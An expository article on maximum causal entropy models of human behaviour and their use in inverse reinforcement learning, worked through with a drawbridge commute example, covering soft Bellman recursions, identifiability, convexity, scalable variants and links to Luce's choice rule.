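# Maximum causal entropy models of human behaviour and their use in inverse reinforcement learning

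## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

The maximum causal entropy model is a formula for predicting the choices of a person who acts step by step and learns about the world along the way. Brian Ziebart, Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey of Carnegie Mellon University published it in 2010. The formula gives every available action some probability, with higher probabilities for actions that better serve the person's goals. Researchers often use it in reverse, recording what someone does and looking for the goals that would make those actions likely. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Roboticists took it up because it is often easier to show a machine a task than to write down what counts as doing it well. Economists study much the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, as described in Rawat and Rust's survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse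 Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### A commute as a decision problem

Both fields describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. It consists of states (the situations the person can be in), actions, dynamics (the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next) and a reward function, which gives a number for each state and action and represents what the person wants. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there.

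For example, a commuter wants to reach work quickly, so her reward for each stretch of road is minus the number of minutes it takes. At home she has two actions, taking the motorway or taking the river road. The motorway always takes 30 minutes. The river road takes 10 minutes to a drawbridge, which is down on half of all mornings, and she finds out only when she gets there. If the bridge is down, she can cross it and reach work in another 10 minutes. If it is up, she can wait, which gets her to work in another 30 minutes, or turn off through the town, which takes another 25.

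A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each can expect. A reward that comes t steps later usually enters the sum multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, finds the best possible total by working backwards from the end:

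V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, meaning the most reward she can expect from there on, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. With γ = 1, the value at the lowered bridge is −10 and the value at the raised bridge is −25, since turning off is better than waiting. The river road is worth −10 + ½(−10) + ½(−25) = −27.5, compared with −30 for the motorway. With γ = 0.9, the minutes after she reaches the bridge count for a tenth less, and the river road is worth −25.75.

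Someone who plans perfectly takes the river road every morning, but real commuters vary their routes. Rawat and Rust point out that the equation always gives one best action in each state, except when actions tie exactly, so behaviour that varies cannot in general be optimal.

### The inverse problem and its many answers

In reinforcement learning, a machine is given a reward and finds a good policy through trial and error. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the opposite problem of finding the reward from optimal behaviour. They worked out the full set of reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal, but this set is large, so the policy alone does not identify the reward.

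A commuter who takes the river road every morning may want to save time, avoid motorways or look at the water. A reward of zero everywhere fits her behaviour just as well, because every policy then earns the same total, so hers is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that the reward stays undetermined even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour. Recording more mornings of the same commute would therefore not show which reward is hers.

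Watching her in a different environment might narrow down what she wants. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguity that new environments can reduce from the ambiguity that no experiment can reduce. If she moves to a town where the fast road has no view, a driver who wants to save time and one who wants to see the water would choose different roads. But a reward of zero everywhere fits whatever she does in any town, because it makes all actions equally good. A method guaranteed to recognise a person who wants nothing would therefore also have to conclude that some people who want something want nothing.

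Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that doubling every reward never changes which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping, an adjustment whose effects cancel over a whole trip except for a fixed amount set by the starting point. Other differences between rewards do change the best policy, though perhaps only in states the observer never saw the person enter. For example, someone who watched the commuter only on mornings when the bridge was down does not know what she does when it is up.

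Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it is a convention that nothing in the behaviour supports. The commuter above, for example, prefers the river road by only two and a half minutes. The approach also needs her to be optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this criticism of a later method that also relied on margins, which struggles when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the rest. That happens often, they wrote, because people make mistakes and because the model may leave out things they respond to.

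### Copying someone without knowing their reward

Between those two papers came a way to do as well as an expert without deciding which reward is the right one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had highway driving in mind, a task that they could perform but for which they doubted they could write down a reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = θ · φ(s). The list φ(s) records measurable facts about a state, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and θ holds the weight of each. Since the weights stay the same throughout the drive, they come outside the sum:

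E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t) ] = θ · E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ]

The expectation on the right gives the policy's feature expectations, which are the average totals of the measured quantities under that policy. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn equal expected reward, whatever θ is. If their feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, their expected rewards differ by at most ε. These results hold only if the features capture everything in the true reward. Otherwise, a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations can still do worse than the expert, by an amount that grows with what the features leave out.

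Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their algorithm need not find the expert's true reward. Whether this is a defect depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using it to imitate someone and using it to learn what they want. In imitation, the reward is only a means of reproducing behaviour, so a false one is good enough if it reproduces that behaviour correctly. In learning what someone wants, the aim is to find the reward itself.

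Suppose an observer decides that the commuter loves the water, when she only wants to save time. A car that copies her will take the river road in either case. But if the city widens the motorway so that the trip takes 15 minutes, a car that acts on the false reward will still take the river road. Such errors stay hidden while the situation stays the same, and appear when someone uses the reward in a new one. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and has changed the tax so little that past records cannot show what a lower one would do. Economists there estimated what car owners want, then computed how people would behave under unprecedented tax rates. A mistaken reward would have made that forecast wrong, and no past data could have revealed the error.

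Some applications fall between the two uses. Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. For that purpose, the reward has to rank routes well on roads that people already use, but it doesn't have to capture everything travellers care about.

Even for pure imitation, matching averages does not determine which policy to use. Suppose a commuter can take three routes to work that differ only in having 0, 5 or 10 miles of motorway, and her trips average 6 motorway miles. If motorway miles are the only feature, a positive weight makes it optimal always to take the route with 10, and a negative weight makes it optimal always to take the route with 0, so neither gives an average of 6. Her behaviour is optimal only if the weight is exactly zero, but then every route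 is equally good and there is no basis for predicting which she will take.

Policies that are not optimal can match her average, but many different ones do. She might take the 5-mile route on 80 percent of days and the 10-mile route on the rest, or take the 10-mile route on 60 percent of days and avoid the motorway on the other 40 percent. Abbeel and Ng allowed for mixtures, in which a random choice at the start of each trip decides which policy to follow, but their guarantee covers only the reward a mixture earns, and these two mixtures earn the same. Ziebart and colleagues objected that nobody had offered a principle for choosing among the policies that match.

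### The least committed guess

The principle they chose came from physics, by way of information theory. The entropy of a probability distribution, as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, is

H = −Σ p log p

and it measures how uncertain the outcome is. With logarithms to base 2, a certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin has 1 and a fair die about 2.58. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed a rule for assigning probabilities on partial information: among all the distributions that agree with what is known, take the one with the highest entropy. For Jaynes, as *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* explains, equal probabilities are the least prejudiced choice under total ignorance. Someone who knows a little more should use all of that information and nothing beyond it.

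A loaded die shows how the rule works. Over very many rolls the die has averaged 4.5, where a fair one would average 3.5, and nothing else is known about it. One distribution that fits is an even split between fours and fives. Its entropy is only 1 bit, and it amounts to a claim that the die never lands on a six, for which there is no evidence. To find the distribution with the most entropy, one maximises H while holding the average at 4.5 and the total probability at 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p_k = λk + constant for each face k, and hence

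p_k ∝ exp(λk)

An average of 4.5 requires λ ≈ 0.37. Faces one to six have probabilities of about 5.4, 7.9, 11.4, 16.5, 24.0 and 34.7 percent, so each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower one. The entropy is 2.33 bits, slightly less than a fair die's.

These numbers describe a state of knowledge. The die may well land only on four and five, and looking at the individual rolls would settle whether it does. Jaynes's rule likewise yields a defensible guess about a person's behaviour from a few averages, but whether people behave that way is an empirical question.

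### Probability over whole paths

Ziebart and colleagues applied the rule to complete paths through a decision process. In place of the face of the die they put the path's feature totals f(path), and the same calculation gives

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path))

Paths with equal reward have equal probability, and the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward. For the commuter who averages 6 motorway miles, the formula gives a single prediction, with probabilities of about 24, 32 and 44 percent for the three routes and a weight of roughly 0.06 per motorway mile. The nonzero weight can naturally be read as a mild taste for motorways that she does not follow every day.

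The search for the weights starts with any values and computes the feature averages they predict. It then raises the weight of each feature that the person's trips contain more of than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the predicted averages match those in the trips. When each action has only one possible outcome, this search cannot get stuck at a false optimum. The weights it reaches also make the recorded trips as probable as possible.

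Ziebart and colleagues' formula assigns probabilities to whole paths. They compared it with an earlier rule that sets probabilities separately at each junction, according to the value of the best route onward. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. The junction rule splits the traffic evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. On the way back, the forks are in different places, so the junction rule gives different percentages even though the driver's preferences haven't changed.

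The authors designed the method for the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and on a road map a turn leads where the map shows. Chance was harder to handle. For actions with uncertain outcomes they multiplied the weight of each path by the probabilities of the chance events along it:

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path)) × Π T(s′ | s, a)

They presented this as an approximation, good if randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

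The drawbridge example shows how the formula can go wrong. There are four possible paths: the motorway at 30 minutes, the river road with the bridge down at 20, and the river road with the bridge up at 35 or 40. If each minute has a weight of −0.1, the formula implies that the bridge is down on 74 percent of the mornings when she takes the river road. It is actually down on half of all mornings, whatever she does, so the formula wrongly treats the bridge's position as partly her choice.

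Gleave and Toyer attribute the fault to how the path formula handles probabilities. Inside the exponential, a chance of one half becomes a fixed penalty of log 2, and a good enough outcome outweighs any fixed penalty. In their example, a longer route always reaches the goal, which has a reward of 1. A shortcut reaches the goal half of the time and otherwise ends in disaster, which has a reward of −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average, but if the discount factor is small enough, the path formula predicts that the person will favour it.

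The exact formula that Ziebart and colleagues were approximating has the same problem. It first draws an outcome for every possible action, then spreads probability over the paths that those outcomes allow, as if the commuter left home already knowing what position the bridge would be in. But people cannot base a choice on chance events that have not happened yet. The 2010 model therefore replaces the entropy of whole paths with causal entropy, which sums the randomness of each action given only what the person knew when taking it, and excludes the randomness of the bridge.

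## How the principle is derived and computed

### Separating the person's choices from chance

A morning on the river road mixes the commuter's choices with the luck of the drawbridge. To measure the randomness of the choices alone, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, used a concept from information theory, causally conditioned probability. For a trip with states s_1 to s_n and actions a_1 to a_n, it is

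P(a ‖ s) = Π P(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

The double bar means that each action depends only on earlier actions and the states up to that moment. In the ordinary conditional probability P(a | s), each action depends on the whole sequence of states, including later ones, which often reveal what the action was. For example, the commuter's presence at the drawbridge at ten past eight shows that she took the river road, so her first choice has no randomness left once the whole sequence is given.

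Causal entropy is the expected value of −log P(a ‖ s), which equals the sum of the entropies of the separate actions:

H(a ‖ s) = Σ H(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1})

The dynamics have a causally conditioned probability too, P(s ‖ a), in which each state depends on earlier states and actions. The probability of a whole trip is the product of the two, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

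H(s, a) = H(a ‖ s) + H(s ‖ a)

The joint entropy on the left is therefore the causal entropy plus the entropy of the dynamics. Suppose the commuter takes the river road on 80 percent of mornings and, when the bridge is up, waits half the time. Her first choice has an entropy of 0.72 bits. She faces the second choice on 40 percent of mornings, and it has an entropy of one bit each time, so it adds 0.4 bits. Her causal entropy is 1.12 bits. The bridge adds one bit on each of the 80 percent of mornings when she drives up to it, or 0.8 bits on average, so the joint entropy is 1.92 bits.

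The bridge's share of the joint entropy grows with the number of mornings she spends on the river road. Maximising joint entropy therefore puts her there more often, merely because the outcome is unpredictable. Gleave and Toyer describe this as a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. If an observer knows the odds of the bridge and nothing about the commuter, maximising joint entropy puts her on the river road on 74 percent of mornings, and maximising causal entropy on 59 percent. The causal figure is still above one half because the river road can lead to a second choice, and causal entropy includes the randomness of her choices. Where every action has only one possible outcome, the entropy of the dynamics is zero and the two rules agree.

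### From matching averages to a recursion

The 2010 problem is to find, among all policies with the person's feature expectations, the one with the highest causal entropy. The dynamics are an input, so the observer has to know them already. With the discount factor that Gleave and Toyer include, the problem is to

maximise E_π[ −Σ γ^t log π(a_t | s_t) ]

subject to E_π[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ] = the same average in the person's trips

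with the action probabilities in each state summing to 1. (On a trip of fixed length the policy may also depend on the number of steps left, which the formulas here leave out.)

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to replace it with a price. Giving each feature a price, and collecting the prices in a list θ, produces the Lagrangian:

L(π, θ) = causal entropy + θ · (predicted features − observed features)

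At fixed prices the observed features are a constant, so the policy has to maximise only

E_π[ Σ γ^t ( θ · φ(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

The Lagrangian has the form of an ordinary decision problem with reward r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) and a bonus of −log π that is larger for less likely actions. The reward term comes from the constraints that match the feature averages, with θ as their Lagrange multipliers, and was not assumed at the outset.

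As with the Bellman equation, the solution starts from the end. In the last state, the best probabilities maximise Σ π(a) [ r(s, a) − log π(a) ]. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, gives log π(a) = r(s, a) + constant. So π(a) is proportional to exp r(s, a), and substituting this back shows that the maximum is log Σ exp r(s, a). One step earlier the calculation is the same, except that each action's reward now also includes the expected value of what follows. This gives three equations that hold at every step:

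Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the actions

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

This is the first theorem of the 2010 paper. V is the soft value of a state and Q is the soft value of an action. The equations differ from the Bellman equation only in having a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. The log-sum-exp of several numbers exceeds the largest of them by at most the logarithm of how many there are. The average over next states, Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), stays outside the exponential, so the person cannot choose which next state a random transition produces.

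The commuter example uses a weight of −0.1 per minute and no discounting. At the raised bridge, waiting has a soft value of −3 and turning off through the town has one of −2.5, so she turns off on 62 percent of the mornings when she finds the bridge up. The soft value of being at the raised bridge is −2.03, which is higher than the value of either action because the model counts the randomness of her choice as a gain. This is equivalent to being 20 minutes from work, although her fastest route takes 25. The river road then has a value of −1 − ½(1) − ½(2.03) = −2.51, against −3 for the motorway, so she takes it on 62 percent of mornings. The bridge is down on half of those mornings, which matches its actual probability of being down, whereas the path formula with the same weight gave 74 percent.

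The 2010 equations contain no inverse temperature β, since doubling it has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every weight. With β, they become V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)) and π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). Including β is useful when several people share a reward but follow it with different reliability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a standard baseline that gives each demonstrator a separate β, fixed in advance, and fits one reward to all of them.

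Some decision problems have no last step from which to work backwards. If γ is below 1, one can start from any values and apply the equations repeatedly, and Gleave and Toyer cite proofs that this converges to a single solution. The path formula is harder to use here. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) note in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* that a probability distribution over infinitely long paths becomes ill-defined, and that discounted causal entropy does not need one.

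### Two claims about convexity

Setting a derivative to zero finds the best solution only if the problem has no false optima, and convex problems have none. A maximisation problem is convex if the quantity to maximise is concave and the average of any two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Ziebart and colleagues call their problem convex, while Gleave and Toyer, who derive the same recursion, write that the problem is "not convex in general". Both are right because they solve for different unknowns.

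Gleave and Toyer treat the action probabilities in each state as the unknowns. Suppose a bridge on the river road is up on half of mornings, and the record shows a commuter waiting at it on 20 percent of mornings. She might take the river road every day and wait at 40 percent of raised bridges, or take it on 40 percent of days and wait whenever the bridge is up. Averaging the two policies entry by entry has her take the river road on 70 percent of days and wait at 70 percent of raised bridges. She then waits on 24.5 percent of mornings, which doesn't fit the record. The set of policies that fit the record is therefore not convex, because the frequency of waiting depends on the product of two unknowns. Anahtarci and colleagues also attribute the non-convexity to the requirement to match features.

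Ziebart and colleagues use the causally conditioned probabilities P(a ‖ s) as unknowns, one for each whole sequence of states and actions. Each is already the product of the action probabilities at every step, so expected features are a weighted sum of the unknowns, with weights that come from the dynamics. The rule that actions cannot depend on future states is also linear, so the average of two solutions that satisfy the constraints now satisfies them too. In the example, the averaged solution has her taking the river road on 70 percent of days and waiting at 57 percent of raised bridges, so she waits on 20 percent of mornings.

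Anahtarci and colleagues get the same result with more manageable unknowns, the discounted frequencies with which the person takes each action in each state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term "hidden convexity" for problems like this one, which become convex after an invertible change of variables. Each set of frequencies corresponds to exactly one policy in the states the person can reach, so the change of variables does not affect which policy is best, and the recursion finds the optimum.

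### Learning the weights

The recursion gives the policy for any set of weights, but the observer still has to find the weights whose policy matches the person's average features. The second theorem gives the gradient for adjusting the weights, which is the difference between observed and predicted features, as it was for the path formula. Each round of the search has three steps.

1. A backward pass runs the recursion from the last step to the first and yields the action probabilities.
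2. A forward pass starts from the initial state and computes how often the person reaches each state, multiplying by the action probabilities and the dynamics at every step. Adding up the features of those states and actions gives the predicted averages.
3. Each weight then changes in proportion to the difference for its feature.

Suppose the commuter's trips average 28.5 minutes over a long record, and minutes are the only feature. At a weight of −0.1, the forward pass predicts an average of 29.0 minutes. Her actual average is lower, so the search lowers the weight. It settles at about −0.33, where the model predicts that she takes the river road on 71 percent of mornings and turns off at 84 percent of raised bridges. Like the problem it comes from, the search has no false optimum, because the soft value at the start of a trip is a convex function of the weights. The path formula had this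 guarantee only for actions with certain outcomes, but here it also holds for actions with uncertain ones.

As before, these weights also make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Gleave and Toyer show why by writing the log probability of each choice as Q(s, a) − V(s) and replacing Q with the reward plus the discounted expected V of the next state. When one adds up the steps of a trip, the V of each state cancels, on average, against the expected V from the step before. Only the first V remains:

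average log-likelihood = θ · (observed features) − V(start)

Increasing a weight slightly changes the first term in proportion to the observed amount of that feature, and changes V(start) in proportion to the predicted amount. The slope of the likelihood is thus observed minus predicted features, the same as before. (If γ is below 1, later choices count for less in this sum, so it is a discounted likelihood and no longer a true probability.)

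This second derivation of the algorithm does not require a linear reward. A neural network can replace θ · φ(s, a), and the observer adjusts its parameters to raise the likelihood. Gleave and Toyer concede that feature matching then no longer justifies the method, but add that it seems to work well in practice. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual fitting procedure, which alternates between training the policy and adjusting the reward.

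The words "on average" matter when records are short. Suppose on ten mornings the commuter takes the motorway four times and the river road six times. By luck, the bridge is down on five of those six mornings, and on the other she turns off through the town. Her trips average 25.5 minutes. But the bridge is down only half the time, so no policy can average less than 27.5 minutes, and an observer trying to match 25.5 will keep lowering the weight forever. This kind of luck doesn't affect the likelihood of her actions in the same way, because the likelihood depends only on how probable each action was in the state where she took it. It peaks at a weight of about −0.22.

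For this reason the first theorem requires that some policy can achieve the observed averages. Ziebart and colleagues meet this requirement by combining the person's choices with the known dynamics. She took the river road six times in ten and turned off the one time she found the bridge up. With a fair bridge, a trip following those habits takes 28.5 minutes on average, which gives a weight of −0.33, as above. The gap between −0.22 and −0.33 arises because ten mornings are a small sample, and it closes as more mornings are recorded.

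The theorem also requires every action to have a nonzero probability. If the commuter always took the river road and always turned off at a raised bridge, no finite weight would reproduce her behaviour, and the search would again diverge. Ziebart and colleagues mention the usual remedies, which are to accept a match within a small tolerance or to penalise large weights.

### The worst-case guarantee

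The third theorem gives a reason to use this policy for prediction even if nobody knows how the person really decides. Imagine a forecaster who announces, before every action, a probability for each thing the person might do. When the person acts, the forecaster pays a penalty of −log of the probability announced for that action. An opponent decides how the person behaves, subject to two restrictions: the feature averages must equal the observed ones, and the dynamics must be the known ones. Announcing the maximum causal entropy probabilities minimises the expected penalty in the worst case:

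min over P, max over P̃, of E_P̃[ −log P(a ‖ s) ]

where P is the forecast and P̃ the actual behaviour.

With no discounting, the cancellation from the likelihood calculation gives a short proof that the maximum causal entropy forecast minimises the worst-case expected penalty. Its expected penalty is V(start) − θ · (observed features), which depends on the person's behaviour only through the feature averages. Those averages are the same for every behaviour the opponent may choose, so the opponent cannot increase the penalty. Any other forecast does at least as badly if the person follows the maximum causal entropy policy, because a logarithmic penalty is lowest on average when the announced probabilities are the true ones.

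At a weight of −0.33, the expected penalty for the commuter is 1.09 bits a morning. Suppose she keeps to the habits of those ten mornings, taking the motorway on 40 percent of days and always turning off at a raised bridge. The model wrongly predicts that she takes the motorway on 29 percent of days and waits at 16 percent of raised bridges, but its expected penalty is still 1.09 bits. A forecaster who knew her habits would have an expected penalty of 0.97 bits.

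The guarantee covers predictions of her actions in the same environment, given correct averages. The theorem does not assume that she has a reward, so it does not establish what she wants. If she took the motorway whenever she had slept badly, the forecasts would be just as good, but −0.33 per minute would not describe any preference of hers. Gleave and Toyer write that the resemblance between the soft recursion and the Bellman equation makes us only "(somewhat) justified" in reading θ as the weights of a reward. To infer her goals from θ, an observer must also assume that she chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q.

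### A safe action and a gamble

Ziebart and colleagues point out that the older path formula offers no such guarantee when actions have uncertain outcomes. A single choice, with β = 1, shows how much the two methods can differ. A safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 3 or −3 with equal chance, averaging 0.

In the causal model, the soft values are 1 for the safe action and ½(3) + ½(−3) = 0 for the gamble, so the person picks the safe action with probability e / (e + 1), or 73 percent.

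The older method takes the exponential first and the average second. The value of the gamble becomes

log( ½e³ + ½e⁻³ ) = log cosh 3 ≈ 2.31

and the probability of the safe action falls to e / (e + cosh 3), or 21 percent. The term for winning is about 400 times as large as the term for losing, so the possible loss hardly affects the result. Among the paths on which the person gambles, the formula has her winning 99.8 percent of the time with what is supposed to be a fair coin.

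The figure of 2.31 is almost exactly 3 − log 2, the prize for winning minus the path formula's penalty for a chance of one half. This penalty doesn't grow with the stakes, so higher stakes make the error worse. If the gamble pays 10 or −10, its average is still 0, and under the causal model she still chooses the safe action 73 percent of the time. Under the older method she chooses it about once in 4,000 times.

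The older formula's false optimism also distorts what an observer infers. Suppose the person follows the causal model, puts a weight of 1 on the payoff, and picks the safe action 73 percent of the time. An observer using the older formula cannot reproduce her choices with any weight, because the formula never gives the safe action a probability above 51 percent. The best fit has a weight of about 0.12. The observer would conclude that she barely cares about the payoff, when she does care about it but cannot control the coin.

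Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the older formula gives the distribution over paths that departs least from the dynamics while matching the observed features. They measured departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Their derivation replaces the heuristic argument that originally supported the formula in uncertain environments. It also explains the optimism, since the distribution that departs least from the dynamics may still depart from them somewhat. For example, changing a fair coin so that it always comes up heads has a divergence of log 2, the same penalty as in the gamble. Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms for the older model computed its predictions only approximately, and that exact computation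 improved the rewards it learned. Exact computation does not remove the optimism, however, because the formula still treats the person as able to influence chance outcomes.

### What the person knows and what the observer sees

The commuter always knows where she is, but many decisions depend on things the person cannot see. Ziebart and colleagues describe such decisions with influence diagrams, which decision analysts use to draw a problem as a network of decisions, uncertain quantities and utilities. The arrows into a decision come from whatever the person can observe when making it. Analysts normally use such a diagram to find the best decision, but the 2010 method uses it to compute the probability of each decision. The diagram must have perfect recall, meaning that the person remembers every relevant observation.

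In their example, a mechanic working on a car that will not start sees the results of tests but not the condition of every part. The causal entropy, H(a ‖ o), then conditions each action on past observations instead of states, and the calculation averages over the possible conditions of the hidden parts to obtain the probability of the next observation and the expected features. The recursion is otherwise unchanged, but it takes more computation because the action probabilities now depend on the whole history of tests and repairs, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every step.

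In other cases the observer has a poor view of the behaviour; for example, a camera may not show clearly which way someone turned. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) extends the method to noisy records by alternating between estimating what the person probably did and refitting the model to that estimate.

The unknown process in the derivation need not be a person. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's later journal article, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (2013), presents maximum causal entropy as a general way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* treats the actions as known and estimates how the world responds to them. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*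 keeps the person as the unknown but infers the limits people respect, such as social norms. Its convergence proof covers environments small enough to list state by state, and a practical version handles more complex ones.

### Beyond small known worlds

The backward pass has to visit every state in each round of learning, and it requires the probability of every transition. This is feasible for a small grid or a simplified street map, but not for a robot arm with a camera.

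Rawat and Rust describe soft Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method from 2017 that estimates the soft values by trial and error. The algorithm takes an action, records the next state, and moves its estimate of Q slightly towards the reward plus the soft value of that state. Over many tries, these adjustments average out the randomness in the transitions, so the algorithm doesn't need the transition probabilities. But this only computes a policy for a given reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward changes after every round, and solving the whole problem again each time would take an extremely large amount of computation.

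Guided cost learning, from 2016, avoided most of that computation. As Gleave and Toyer explain, it estimates the predicted features from trips sampled from a policy that is easy to sample. It weights each trip by exp(its reward) divided by its probability under that policy, which corrects for the difference between the policy's trips and those the model would predict. The correction is unreliable if the two differ greatly, so after each change to the reward, the method improves the sampling policy with a few steps of reinforcement learning, without having to solve the problem fully in any round.

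Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which followed soon after, turned the search into a contest between two neural networks. One tries to tell the person's actions from those of a learned policy, and the training of the policy rewards it for actions that the classifier mistakes for the person's. The classifier gives the probability that an action came from the person as

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

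If the adversarial training converges, the policy matches the person's and D is one half everywhere, so f(s, a) equals log π(a | s), or Q(s, a) − V(s). f therefore measures an action's value relative to the state's soft value. Recovering the reward from f requires further assumptions about the dynamics.

Both methods lose some of what the 2010 paper gained. Guided cost learning returns to the path formula. The main theoretical results for the adversarial method assume that the outcome of each action is certain, so they don't cover environments with gambles like the one above. Gleave and Toyer report that the adversarial method succeeded on standard simulated control tasks and some Atari games.

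Elsewhere the basic loop has changed little. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still matches sampled features while alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is Google's model of route preferences on road networks, which has 360 million parameters.

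A recent successor does most of the work before it sees any demonstration. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, first let a machine explore by itself, proposing goals and practising how to reach them with a policy that keeps its entropy high. After that, a single demonstration is enough. The machine infers which goal the demonstrator was heading for and uses the policy it already has for that goal, with no contest between networks and no further training. The inference follows Bayes' rule:

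P(goal | trip) ∝ P(goal) × exp( reward of the trip for that goal − log Z )

Z is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all possible trips for the goal, each weighted by the probabilities of the chance events along it, so it is large for goals that are easy to reach. If every road in a city leads to the central square, a driver who passes through it gives little evidence of wanting to be there. Wantlin and colleagues proved that an earlier method that doesn't correct for this systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator is doing, and their own method outperformed earlier ones on the control tasks they tried. Their method assumes that a single goal state is a good summary of what the demonstrator wants. They also write the probability of a trip in the path form, which is exact only when the outcome of every action is certain.

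## What the model assumes about a person

### A forecast or a theory of choice

At a weight of −0.1 per minute, the model predicts that the commuter turns off at 62 percent of raised bridges. This prediction can be read as a forecast by an observer who knows only her averages, just as the probabilities for the loaded die expressed what someone knew about the die. It can also be read as a theory of how she chooses, in which she wants to save time but something else makes her wait at the other 38 percent.

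Ziebart and colleagues mainly defended their model as a way to forecast decisions. They wrote that the utilities in their influence diagrams should be read as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions". On that view, the weights help determine the forecast but need not measure what anyone enjoys. Gleave and Toyer instead describe a person who maximises her reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. The bonus allows the model to treat her worse actions as random mistakes.

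The worst-case guarantee covers only the forecast. An observer who wants to know the commuter's goals, or what she would do if the motorway were wider, has to rely on the theory of choice, which could be wrong.

Psychologists and economists have derived the same formula from different assumptions about people. They disagree about where the randomness comes from, and so about what a machine should do when it sees someone wait at the bridge.

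### Luce's choice rule

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choices from a menu: the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is on offer. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks should still pick it twice as often when there is also juice. As Matějka and McKay recount in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Luce showed that the axiom leads to a simple formula. Each option x has a positive number v(x), and

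P(x) = v(x) / Σ v(y), summing over the menu

Writing v(x) as exp(β r(x)) gives the form that economists call the logit and computer scientists call the softmax. For a single menu, this adds no assumption, because every positive number is the exponential of some real number. It becomes an assumption when r must be a specific quantity, such as minus the number of minutes a route takes.

With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to

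P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

This is the Bradley–Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is now a standard way to learn a reward from comparisons, in which people pick the better of two options, such as two answers from a chatbot. The ranking methods that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses as a baseline fit rewards this way. A comparison is a one-step decision with two actions, so these methods use the simplest case of the maximum causal entropy model and share its assumptions about how people err.

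Luce's axiom describes a pattern in choices and does not explain why the same person sometimes has tea and sometimes coffee.

### Tastes that the observer cannot see

Economists have an explanation in which the person makes no mistakes. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to decisions with many steps. The reward for an action combines r(s, a), which the observer can model, with a taste shock ε(a), which only the person sees. For example, the commuter may want to finish a song in the car or look at the boats. She knows her tastes each morning and takes the best action given them, but her choices look random to an observer who doesn't know them.

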